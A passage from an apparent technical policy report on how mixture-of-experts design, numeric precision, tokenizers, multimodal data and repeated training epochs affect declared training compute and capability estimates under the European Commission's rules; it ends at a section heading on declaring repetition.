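*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of experiments, with more than 280 models of up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. Each token went to a single expert. The paper fits one law to both dense models and mixtures. In this law, the number of experts affects both the size of each penalty and the rate at which it shrinks. For a fixed compute budget, more experts always lowered the predicted loss, provided the developer also chose the best model size and token count for that number of experts. The table shows some of those choices and the ratio of tokens to active parameters calculated from each.

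| Budget (FLOP) | Experts | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁰ | 1 (dense) | 1.7 billion | 9.7 billion | 6 |
| 10²⁰ | 8 | 0.99 billion | 17 billion | 17 |
| 10²⁰ | 32 | 0.67 billion | 24.9 billion | 37 |
| 10²² | 1 (dense) | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion | 5 |
| 10²² | 8 | 14.4 billion | 115.8 billion | 8 |
| 10²² | 32 | 12.2 billion | 136.9 billion | 11 |

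Even the dense rows are far from the conventional 20 tokens per parameter, and the number of experts changes the ratio by a further factor of two to six. An assessor who applied the conventional ratio to DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would infer a dense model with 166 billion parameters, which matches neither its active nor its total parameter count.

Ludziejewski and colleagues also compared a dense model of 1.1 billion parameters with two mixture-of-experts models, one with two experts and one with four. All three had the same total parameters and training compute. The mixture-of-experts models used 36% and 61% fewer operations per token, so they trained on more tokens with the same compute, and both reached a lower loss than the dense model. A declaration that listed only compute and total parameters would have been identical for all three.

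In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a study from Apple, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) varied the share of experts that are inactive for each token. At a fixed compute budget, the loss kept falling as this share rose, as long as total parameters could also grow. With total parameters fixed, raising the share beyond an optimal point made the model worse.

Abnar and colleagues found that models with the same loss made about the same number of errors on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, however sparse they were. On reading comprehension, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss. The researchers suggest that reading comprehension depends more on how much computation the model does per token than on what it has stored, but they say this needs further analysis and that the small scale of their experiments may limit the findings. Sparser models also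 gained more from writing out their reasoning before answering, which adds computation. Two models with equal loss may therefore differ in ability when one has far fewer active parameters.

### What to declare about the experts

Active and total parameters are the two essential fields, and neither can be calculated from the other or from the training compute. One reason is that the best number of experts depends on the memory of the hardware that runs the model, which must hold every expert, including those a given token doesn't use. For a training budget of 10²² FLOP, Ludziejewski and colleagues calculate that the best number is 4 for a chip with 24 gigabytes of memory, 16 for one with 80 gigabytes and at least 32 for a group of eight 80-gigabyte chips. An assessor who doesn't know how the developer planned to run the model cannot guess which number the developer chose.

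To apply the newer scaling laws, an assessor also needs the number of experts per layer, the number each token uses, how many of those are shared, and the width of one expert. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* by Tencent researchers (2025) draws on 446 experiments, and its scaling law includes the number of active experts and the ratio of shared ones, along with tokens and the total and active parameter counts. It finds that the best proportion of active parameters falls as the total grows, so a proportion typical of small models would be a poor guess for a large one.

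Plain counts and widths are safer to declare than derived measures, whose definitions vary more. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) deliberately defines granularity differently from the group that introduced the term. Even "active parameters" has more than one meaning. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) leaves out embeddings, the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers. In DeepSeek-V3, the input table and the matching output table have about 0.9 billion parameters each, so the definition can change the 37 billion count by up to 5%.

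### Number formats and the hardware count

Computers store a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a mantissa that holds its digits. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16 and FP8 uses 8. BF16, another 16-bit format, has a longer exponent than FP16 and a shorter mantissa. DeepSeek's version of FP8 has a three-bit mantissa, so it can represent only eight values from 1 up to, but not including, 2. Rounding to the nearest one can change a number by up to about 6%.

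Halving the number of bits used to store each number typically doubles a chip's peak speed, and an H100 peaks at about 1,980 trillion FLOP/s in FP8. For DeepSeek-V3's pretraining hours, the simple architecture count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP implies a utilisation of 35% measured against the 16-bit peak, or 17% against the 8-bit peak.

An assessor who has only the chip-hours has the same factor-of-two uncertainty in the total. Assuming the 41% utilisation that Meta reported for Llama, the estimate is 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the 16-bit peak and 7.8 × 10²⁴ with the 8-bit peak. The 16-bit estimate is the better one, although most of the arithmetic was in FP8. Utilisation figures from 16-bit runs are too high for FP8 runs, because FP8 shortens the arithmetic but not the data transfers between chips or other delays. In *μnit Scaling*, Narayan, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained models up to 33% faster in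 FP8, well short of twice as fast. With that speedup, a run with 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic would have only 27% in FP8.

DeepSeek-V3 was trained in a mix of formats, so neither peak is strictly correct for it. DeepSeek used FP8 for the main matrix multiplications in both the forward and the backward pass, but kept attention, the router and the output layer in 16 or 32 bits. About 14% of the operations therefore ran at the slower speed, and the combined peak is about 1,730 trillion FLOP/s. The Commission explains how to average peak speeds across different types of chip but gives no method for several formats on one chip. Erben and colleagues would use the peak of the smallest format when models with different formats share a chip, accepting that this may overestimate compute. Overestimating is a reasonable precaution when compute is checked against a threshold, but it makes capability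 predictions less accurate. A better solution is to declare the share of operations in each format.

DeepSeek's chip-hours are also weaker evidence than they appear. The company reports 180,000 hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that rate by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2.664 million hours. The total looks like it was calculated this way from a measured rate. If so, it may leave out time lost to interruptions, and an error in the declared token count would carry over into the hours. A declaration should state whether its hours come from usage records.

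### Whether fewer bits mean less capability

8-bit training seems to reduce quality only slightly when the developer takes care. DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 on two earlier, smaller model designs, training on about a trillion tokens, and the training losses stayed within 0.25% of each other. By the dense-model formula, a 0.25% difference at V3's scale would correspond to about 20% of the compute. That 20% is an upper limit, and DeepSeek considers the difference in loss to be within the random variation between runs. Narayan and colleagues matched the quality of higher-precision training on models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, with every hidden linear layer in FP8.

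These results depended on precautions. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that one extreme value would not make all the others less precise. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits when adding FP8 products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in a preliminary test. DeepSeek therefore moved the running sums into FP32 after every 128 terms. It also kept the master copy of the parameters in higher precision. FP8 training without these measures could produce a worse model from the same number of operations.

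Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed a law for predicting loss in which training with fewer bits has the same effect as reducing the number of parameters. An assessor using it would put a smaller "effective" parameter count into the usual formula. They conclude that training a larger model in lower precision may be the best use of a compute budget. However, *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that a law of this kind, with a single number for precision, fitted floating-point training poorly at low bit counts. The law it proposes instead treats exponent bits, mantissa bits and the size of the groups that share a scale as separate inputs. This law also predicts that in low precision, adding training data beyond a certain point makes the model worse, and that larger models and higher precision can use more data before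 reaching that point.

Developers may also reduce a model's precision after training to make it cheaper to run. Kumar and colleagues found that this does more damage to models trained on more data, and that further pretraining eventually makes the compressed model worse. This is a particular concern for heavily overtrained models such as the smallest Llama. The assessor therefore needs to know the numerical format in which people will use the model as well as the one used in training.

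### Counting every operation equally

The Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues recommend the same rule, arguing that a model trained in FP32 is only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations. The evidence supports this rule from 32 bits down to 8. If each FP8 operation counted as half an operation, DeepSeek-V3's declared compute would fall by more than 40%, even though DeepSeek's own comparison suggests that training in 16-bit would have produced nearly the same loss.

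The rule is harder to apply to BitNet, a design whose weights are all either plus one or minus one. Multiplying by such a weight either keeps a number or flips its sign, so additions replace the multiplications. Based on energy use, Erben and colleagues suggest that the coefficient in the compute formula could then fall from 6 to about 0.16. At 30 billion parameters, a multiplication and an addition take 7.66 picojoules in an FP16 transformer and 0.20 in BitNet, a ratio of 38.3, and 6 divided by 38.3 is 0.16.

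This is an energy saving and does not show that the chip performs 38 times fewer operations. In a footnote, Erben and colleagues describe the result as compute for inference (running a finished model), but they start from 6, which is the coefficient for training. The result also conflicts with their advice, in the same passage, to calculate the operations actually performed. Counted that way, the forward pass takes one addition per weight instead of a multiplication and an addition, and carrying the error back takes one more addition. Working out how to change each weight still takes two operations, because that step multiplies the error by the layer's input and doesn't involve the weight's value. These add up to a coefficient of about 4.

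A one-bit run with DeepSeek-V3's active parameters and training tokens would have a declared compute of 8.8 × 10²² FLOP with a coefficient of 0.16, and 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a coefficient of 4. Only the second figure exceeds 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the Commission begins to treat a language model as general-purpose.

Neither total would predict the model's ability well. If Kumar and colleagues are right that fewer bits act like fewer parameters, a one-bit model should be weaker than an assessor would expect from its operation count, but the assessor cannot tell how much weaker from the 8-bit experiments. The assessor would predict such a model's ability better from its parameter count, token count and bits per weight, using a scaling law fitted to models of the same kind.

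## Token counts under different tokenizers and for images, audio and video

The scaling laws in the earlier sections take the number of training tokens as an input, but the amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Each developer chooses its own tokenizer, so two developers who train on identical text can truthfully declare different token counts.

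### How a tokenizer splits text

Most language models use byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes or characters as tokens, finds the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often in a sample of text, and adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new token. Repeating this step builds fragments and then whole words, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. The tokenizer then applies the same merges to any new text, so words common in the sample become single tokens and rare words stay in pieces.

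The count therefore depends on vocabulary size and the sample. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes between 4 and 9 tokens, depending on the tokenizer. A plain twelve-word English sentence took 18 tokens with the Llama 1 and 2 tokenizer, 15 with Llama 3's and 16 with Llama 4's.

Meta raised the vocabulary from 32,000 entries in Llama 2 to 128,000 in Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that 100,000 of these came from an existing tokenizer and that Meta added 28,000 for languages other than English. On a sample of English, the average token grew from 3.17 to 3.94 characters, so the same text gives about 20% fewer tokens. If all 15.6 trillion training tokens of the 405-billion-parameter model had been English of this kind, Llama 2's tokenizer would have split the same text into 19.4 trillion tokens, and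 training would have taken 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵.

Anthropic's tokenizer change in April 2026 instead raised token counts. According to the model announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, the updated tokenizer turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, independently measured 1.46 times as many on one long prompt and 1.08 times as many on a 30-page PDF. A developer that made this change but kept the same training text could appear to have increased its training data by anywhere from nothing to almost half.

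### One text, two counts and two losses

A tokenizer also changes the loss. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and these add up over a passage to a total that measures how improbable the model found the whole text. Suppose two models, one with each Llama tokenizer, read the same 3,940 characters of English and both arrive at a total of 2,000. They predict the passage equally well. In plain English nearly every character takes one byte, which gives these figures:

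| | Llama 2 tokenizer | Llama 3 tokenizer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bytes of text | 3,940 | 3,940 |
| Tokens | 1,243 | 1,000 |
| Total loss | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Loss per token | 1.61 | 2.00 |
| Bits per byte | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The losses per token differ by 0.39, more than ten times the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. The last row removes the discrepancy by dividing the total by the bytes of text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

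bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss per token / ln 2)

Real models show the same effect. For *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 320 models with ordinary tokenizers. One of these tokenizers splits text into single characters, and another, SuperBPE, can join several words into a token. The table gives the best result for each tokenizer at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, with an approximate loss per token calculated from that result.

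| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Bits per byte | Loss per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single characters | 1.01 | 0.903 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3, with 90% of the vocabulary disabled | 3.71 | 0.847 | 2.18 |
| Llama 3 | 4.57 | 0.848 | 2.69 |
| SuperBPE | 6.16 | 0.858 | 3.66 |

The character model is the worst of the four, even though its loss per token is far lower than the others'. Models with the Llama 3 tokenizer reached the character model's 0.903 bits per byte with about a sixth of the compute. The choice among the other three tokenizers matters much less.

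### Bytes instead of tokens

Limisiewicz and colleagues also looked for the best ratio of text to parameters, using a further 988 models whose architecture lets researchers set the average token length directly. For English, the best ratio stayed close to 60 bytes per parameter whatever the token length. The conventional 20 tokens per parameter matches this only if tokens average three bytes. At 4.57 bytes per token, the equivalent is 13 tokens per parameter.

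With S for the bytes of text and T for the bytes per token, the formula for training compute becomes

C ≈ 6PS/T

and setting S = 60P gives P = √(CT/360). An assessor who has only the FLOP total, and assumes a well-balanced run, would infer a model two and a half times as large with SuperBPE as with single characters. Between the two Llama tokenizers the difference is only 11%. None of these runs used more than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the figure of 60 is an extrapolation for any model near a regulatory threshold.

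For English text, not knowing the tokenizer causes a modest error in a prediction made from the token count. Reading Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens as 19.4 trillion lowers the refitted formula's predicted loss by about 0.002. A declared loss per token is much more misleading when the tokenizer isn't specified.

A weakness of bits per byte is that it can vary with vocabulary size even among models that have learned nothing. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) considers untrained models that give every token the same probability. A larger vocabulary increases the bits per token but splits the text into fewer tokens, and the two effects do not cancel out. On English web text, the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

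They also examined models that had the same design and training documents but used 85 different tokenizers. Lower bits per byte correlated only weakly with better benchmark scores. The strongest correlation, on a set of school mathematics problems, was −0.30. One reason is that bits per byte includes the bits needed to encode an answer in the expected form, while multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks highest. But a strong correlation was unlikely anyway, because the models were close in ability and their scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as they would between repeated runs. Bits per byte can still separate models trained with very different amounts of compute, but a gap of one or two hundredths between models with different tokenizers is probably too small to interpret.

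### Other languages and code

The discrepancies grow outside English. The original Llama vocabulary covered fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, and the tokenizer broke each of the others into three or four single-byte tokens. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023) describes a version with about 18,000 added entries that roughly halved the count for Chinese text. The *Megrez-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on a model built for Chinese and English, compares its tokenizer with Llama 2's in bytes per token:

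| Text | Llama 2 | Megrez |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 3.78 | 4.28 |
| Chinese | 1.87 | 5.02 |
| Code | 2.74 | 2.69 |
| Scientific papers | 2.97 | 3.48 |

A trillion tokens of Chinese is 1.9 trillion bytes of text with one tokenizer and 5.0 trillion with the other. Both tokenizers use almost the same number of tokens for code, about 40% to 60% more per byte than for English, but this gap does not hold for all tokenizers. Roberts and colleagues found that ten newer tokenizers compressed Python from a single software library about as well as English essays. On numbers and emoji, those ten differed by up to a factor of two.

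The amount of text per token varies between samples, even for one tokenizer and one language. Meta measured 3.94 characters per token for Llama 3's tokenizer on its English sample, and Limisiewicz and colleagues measured 4.57 bytes per token on theirs. These rates differ by 16%, about two-thirds of the 24% difference between the two generations of Llama tokenizer. A conversion rate is therefore reliable only if the developer measures it on the training data.

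A byte holds less text in some languages than in others, because the standard encoding uses more bytes per character for some scripts. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that Khmer typically needs three bytes per character where the Latin alphabet needs one. In translations of the same sentences, Limisiewicz and colleagues found that Russian takes 2.0 times as many bytes as English and Hindi 2.6 times. Their best Hindi models scored 0.337 bits per byte and their best English models 0.960, mostly because a byte of Hindi carries less information. When they padded English with dummy bytes to double its length, the English score fell to 0.492. The best ratio of text to parameters was also higher for Russian and Hindi, at about 96 bytes per parameter for both. To compare amounts of text, an assessor needs a separate byte count for each language.

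### How images, audio and video become tokens

A model can take in an image as patches. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A single layer of weights converts each patch into a list of numbers as long as the list for a text token. The model takes these patches as input but produces only text.

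A model that also generates images needs a finite set of image tokens to choose from, called a codebook. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used one with 8,192 entries. An encoder network shrinks the image by a factor of eight in each direction and replaces each cell with the number of the closest entry. An image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, or 256 if the encoder shrinks it by a factor of sixteen. For speech, the paper used a codebook of 2,000 sounds, with 50 tokens per second.

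Models usually process video as a series of still frames, so the token count depends on how many frames the developer samples. At 256 tokens per frame, an hour of video is 0.9 million tokens at one frame per second and 22 million at 24. The count also depends on resolution. Willison found that Claude Opus 4.7 turned a large screenshot into three times as many tokens as its predecessor did, only because the new model accepts larger images. A small image produced almost the same count in both models.

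Counting bytes does not help here, because most of the bytes in an uncompressed image record fine detail that the encoder discards. An image of 256 by 256 pixels takes 196,608 bytes, or 192 for each of its 1,024 tokens, compared with about four for a token of English text. Speech, by contrast, takes many more tokens than its transcript. An hour of speech makes 180,000 tokens at 50 per second, while the words spoken in that hour, at 150 a minute, make only about 12,000 text tokens.

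### What a trillion image tokens are worth

Text, image, audio and video tokens each take about six operations per parameter to process, so they count equally towards a compute total, even though they contribute unequally to what the model learns. *Scaling Law Hypothesis for Multimodal Model* (2024) proposed that performance could still follow a single scaling law once each kind of data is adjusted for how efficiently its tokens compress it. If so, an assessor could convert all the data into equivalent text tokens at fixed rates.

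Later experiments do not support a single set of rates. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, trained small models on text, then on captioned images, and estimated how much each kind of token lowered each kind of loss. A token of image-caption data was worth 0.44 of a text token for predicting ordinary text, while a text token was worth only 0.013 of an image-caption token for predicting captions.

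At those rates, a declared total of 15 trillion tokens is equivalent to 0.2 trillion caption tokens if all of it is text. If 5 trillion are image-caption data, the total is equivalent to 5.1 trillion caption tokens, about 26 times as many, while its equivalent in text tokens falls only from 15 trillion to 12.2 trillion. Adding captions also raised the text loss by a separate amount that grew with their share of the mixture. The rates come mainly from a model of 300 million parameters and may differ in large ones, but the asymmetry is so great that readers can infer very little about a model's ability with images from a combined total.

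Whether two kinds of data help or hinder each other also depends on scale. Aghajanyan and colleagues ran over 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, code, images and speech, and fitted the loss of a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds as

L = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − K + A/P^α + B/D^β

L₁ and L₂ are the losses of models trained on each kind of data alone. K is the reduction in loss from what the two kinds have in common. The last two terms are the loss added by competition between them, which shrinks as the model and its data grow. For speech and text, they predicted that the reduction would exceed the added loss at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than separate models for speech and text.

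That test is stronger evidence than the paper's laws for single kinds of data, because at least some of the constants printed for those laws must be wrong. For the largest text-only run, they give a loss of about 18, while random guessing among the tokenizer's 65,536 tokens would give 11.

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models of up to 4 billion parameters on mixtures of text and images. A tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss on captions by about 13% and on plain text by about 9%. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found that the best amount of visual data grew faster with model size than the best amount of text. A model a hundred times larger would need about 14 times as much visual data per text token, so a mixture that suits a small model would contain too little visual data for a large one.

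Counting only text tokens seems to work fairly well for predicting text ability. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports broadly comparable text performance between multimodal and text-only models trained on the same number of text tokens. For abilities that combine text with images or sound, even a separate count for each type of data may not be enough. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) ran small classification experiments that kept the number of images and audio clips fixed and varied how many came in matching pairs. On questions that required both image and audio, one model stayed at chance until it had been trained on at least about 2,900 pairs, and extra unpaired examples did not help.

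### What to declare about the amount of data

A declaration needs to give the amount of training text in both tokens and bytes. The assessor uses the token count to check the compute total and the byte count to judge how much text the model learned from. The byte count should be split by language, with code listed separately. A developer unwilling to give byte counts could instead name a public tokenizer, or state the average bytes per token for each part of the training data. Any declared loss should be in bits per byte.

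For data other than text, the developer should report the token count for each kind and the number of images, hours of audio or frames of video those tokens represent. The developer should also report image resolution and the share of images or recordings that come with matching text. If a separate encoder processes the images, the developer must also report its parameters and tokens, because Shukor and colleagues add a term for them to the compute formula.

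The European *Model Documentation Form* asks providers to define their unit of data, but not to identify the tokenizer. Its example answer is 15 trillion tokens. For Chinese text, that could be 28 trillion bytes with Llama 2's tokenizer or 75 trillion with Megrez's.

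## Training on repeated text: the data-constrained experiments

A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text again. Each full pass over the data is an epoch, so ten epochs on U unique tokens make D = 10U training tokens. The formula C ≈ 6PD uses only this total, which is correct for counting arithmetic because each token takes about six operations per parameter on every pass.

The model benefits less from a passage as it is repeated. On the first pass, much of the model's error comes from patterns that recur elsewhere, so correcting it improves predictions on other text too. By the tenth pass, the model has learned most of those patterns, and further training mainly makes it memorise the passage. The usual scaling laws cannot represent this change because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, they predict the same loss for fresh tokens as for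 an equal number of repeated ones.

Villalobos and others forecast in 2022 that developers would use up high-quality English text by 2024. Two of the models in the European Commission's 2025 annex were each trained on 36 trillion tokens, but a token total may include any number of repeats, so these figures don't refute the forecast.

### Equal compute, less and less text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. Most of the training text came from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. In one set of runs, they fixed the model size and the total number of tokens, and therefore the FLOP, and varied only how much of the text was unique. Each smaller dataset was a subset of the larger ones, and they reshuffled the text after every epoch. The table gives average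 scores on 19 language tasks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Parameters | Total tokens | FLOP | 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 14 epochs | 44 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8 billion | 55 billion | 9.3 × 10²⁰ | 20.9 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 14.1 |
| 4.2 billion | 84 billion | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 22.1 | 22.8 | 20.6 | 15.2 |
| 8.7 billion | 178 billion | 9.3 × 10²¹ | 26.2 | 26.8 | 22.4 | 18.3 |

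Training for four epochs made no clear difference to the scores and raised the largest model's loss on held-out text by only 0.5%. At 44 epochs, the largest model scored lower than the smallest model after one epoch, despite using ten times as much compute. The scores in the last row come from single runs, so small differences there mean little.

Training loss showed the opposite trend and was lowest for the models with the least unique text, because they had memorised more of that text. An assessor who received only their training losses would rank these models in the wrong order.

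### The effective-data formula

To predict the loss, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each repetition of a token is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the repetitions gives a geometric series, which they approximate as

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here R is the number of repetitions (epochs minus one), and D′ is the effective data, the amount of unique text that would have been equally useful. The fitted R* is 15.4, so each repetition is worth about 6% less than the one before. For small R, D′ is almost the same as the total token count. After about 16 epochs, a further repeated token is worth 37% of a fresh one, and D′ cannot exceed 16.4 times U, however many epochs are run.

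They discount parameters in the same way. A model with more than about one parameter for every 20 unique tokens has an effective size P′ smaller than its actual size, with a constant of 5.3 in place of 15.4. The loss is then

L = 1.87 + 521/P′^0.353 + 1488/D′^0.353

These constants are for C4, so the losses are not comparable with those in the earlier tables. Applied to a model of 8.7 billion parameters and 178 billion training tokens, or 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the formula gives:

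| Unique tokens | Epochs | Effective tokens | Effective parameters | Predicted loss | FLOP for the same loss without repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 178 billion | 1 | 178 billion | 8.7 billion | 2.19 | 9.3 × 10²¹ |
| 44.5 billion | 4 | 166 billion | 7.3 billion | 2.21 | 7.2 × 10²¹ |
| 4.45 billion | 40 | 68 billion | 1.4 billion | 2.40 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ |

Four epochs raise the predicted loss by 0.7%, close to the measured 0.5%. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, even this small increase is equivalent to losing about a fifth of the compute. At 40 epochs, the run is equivalent to one with about one seventeenth of its declared FLOP. That fits the benchmark result, in which a 44-epoch model did worse than one trained with a tenth of the compute.

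### When more epochs make the model worse

Under the formula, further repetition can stop helping but cannot raise the loss. In the experiments, however, the loss of some models, including those trained for 44 epochs, began to rise partway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that their formula underestimates the final loss in these cases. They left many such runs out of the fit, reasoning that a developer would stop training at that point.

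Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens at full value and add a separate penalty for overfitting, the point at which memorising the training text makes predictions on new text worse. The simplest version is

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β + K · R · P/U

where K is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and with the size of the model relative to its unique text. They tested the idea, using a version with more constants, by training the model that each law recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The ordinary scaling law chose 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, the effective-data law 950 million and 7, and their own law 2.2 billion and 3. The third model won, with a loss 0.14 lower than the first.

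This contradicts the advice of Muennighoff and colleagues, who favour smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to constants that the 2023 study took from another group's runs. When they refitted the constants to the study's own single-epoch runs, the discount on parameters almost vanished. That discount accounts for more than two thirds of the predicted rise in loss at 40 epochs in the table above, so the 40-epoch figure of 2.40 is much less reliable than the four-epoch figure.

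Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with fresh-data runs of the same size and compute. The extra loss, in bits per byte, followed

ΔL = 0.0203 · z^1.07, with z = R · P/U

where P includes the parameters that represent individual tokens. For the 8.7-billion-parameter example, this gives an increase of 0.01 at 4 epochs and 2.1 at 40. The effective-data formula gives about 0.005 and 0.08, assuming four bytes per token. Both laws call four epochs cheap, but at 40 they differ by a factor of more than 25. Neither figure for 40 epochs deserves much trust. The largest model behind the newer law had 361 million parameters, and Chai and Xiong trained without the usual measures against overfitting.

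Their results also show that four epochs is not a universal limit. With one billion unique tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs hardly changed. An assessor therefore has to consider the epoch count and the parameter count together.

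### Model G: 61 billion tokens counted as 10 trillion

The European Commission's annex includes a Model G, with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs. The Commission calculates from these figures that the model saw about 10 trillion training tokens and used 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. The figures match those of Meena, a Google chatbot described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020).

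The count is legally and arithmetically sound, and a hardware check would confirm it. Meena's training system processed over 4 million tokens a second for 30 days, or about 10 trillion in total. But under the effective-data formula, those tokens are equivalent to only 1.0 trillion fresh ones. Training once on that much new text would have taken 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, well below the Commission's 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models.

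Declaring parameters and total tokens separately would not reveal the repetition. Model F in the same annex has 2.5 billion parameters, 12 trillion tokens and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the two models are nearly identical on all three measures. The Commission gives no epoch count for Model F. If its tokens were all different, it was trained on almost 200 times as much distinct text as Model G.

The estimate of 1.0 trillion may still be too high, because 164 epochs is far into the range where the formula fails to account for overfitting. Google's researchers found that Meena could overfit its 61 billion tokens, so they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and makes exact memorisation harder.

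### Recipes that tolerate repetition

Stronger measures against overfitting can considerably change the value of repeated text. One such measure is weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training. Lovelace and colleagues found that making it ten times stronger than usual cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. The stronger decay raised the loss in single-epoch training, but with 500 million unique tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best model trained with it had a loss about 0.09 lower than the best model with the usual setting.

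Most diffusion language models learn to fill in tokens that the training program has hidden at random, rather than to predict the next token. The program hides different tokens in each epoch, so the model gets a new task from the same passage. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared diffusion models with ordinary next-token models on limited text and found that diffusion models benefited more from repetition and performed better once compute was high enough.

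*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of this advantage to the random hiding of tokens. It reports that next-token models can match or beat diffusion models when trained with dropout and weight decay. If so, an assessor needs to know the measures taken against overfitting more than the architecture. The R* of 15.4 applies to the 2023 training recipe, and a developer with a better recipe could get more from 40 epochs than the formula predicts.

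### What counts as unique

The unique-token count depends on how the developer looks for duplicates, because web collections contain many copies and near-copies of the same page. Muennighoff and colleagues removed every document in C4 that shared a run of 100 characters with another, which reduced the collection from 178 billion tokens to 21 billion. One pass over the original collection, ordinarily counted as one epoch, is more than eight epochs under this strict rule.

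The strict count is not necessarily better for prediction. The extra deduplication can remove a page because of one shared legal notice, even if the rest is new. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted R* to C4 without this step. Entering 21 billion unique tokens into the formula would reduce the effective data for one pass from 178 billion tokens to 145 billion, even though the training was the same. In a separate test with a 146-million-parameter model, 59 epochs was best with or without the extra deduplication.

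How much text deduplication removes also depends on which part of the collection the program searches. The researchers could not search all of OSCAR, a noisier web collection, at once. Under the same 100-character rule, deduplicating a quarter of it kept less than 5% of the full collection, while removing documents that overlapped with that quarter from the whole collection kept 31%.

Character matching does not detect rephrased text. If a model rewrites a page in ten ways, each version repeats the same facts in new wording. In one experiment, Chai and Xiong tested a weaker form of variation by splitting the same text into different tokens on each reading. This lowered the loss by 0.15 bits per byte at 16 epochs but raised it slightly at four or fewer. New wording may therefore help when text is repeated many times, but rewritten pages should not count as unique text unless they are labeled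 as rewritten.

Developers also upsample, repeating sources they consider valuable more often than the rest. An average epoch count does not show this. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, of which 9 trillion are read once and 1 trillion come from reading 10 billion tokens 100 times, the average is only 1.1 epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hernandez and others in which this same pattern, repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times, significantly degraded the model.

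Milder upsampling raises the loss less. When Chai and Xiong took half of the training tokens from a subset read eight times, the loss rose by 0.02 to 0.03 bits per byte. The source of the text mattered more when they repeated all of the training data. A model with 59 million parameters trained for 16 epochs on code ended with a loss 0.16 bits per byte above the best result for code, while 16 epochs on books did no damage.

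Text in small languages is often repeated more than the rest of the training data. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering a web collection for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian leaves on the order of 100 million tokens. A developer may train on those tokens many times and on the English text only once, and the combined count would show almost no repetition.

### What to declare about repetition

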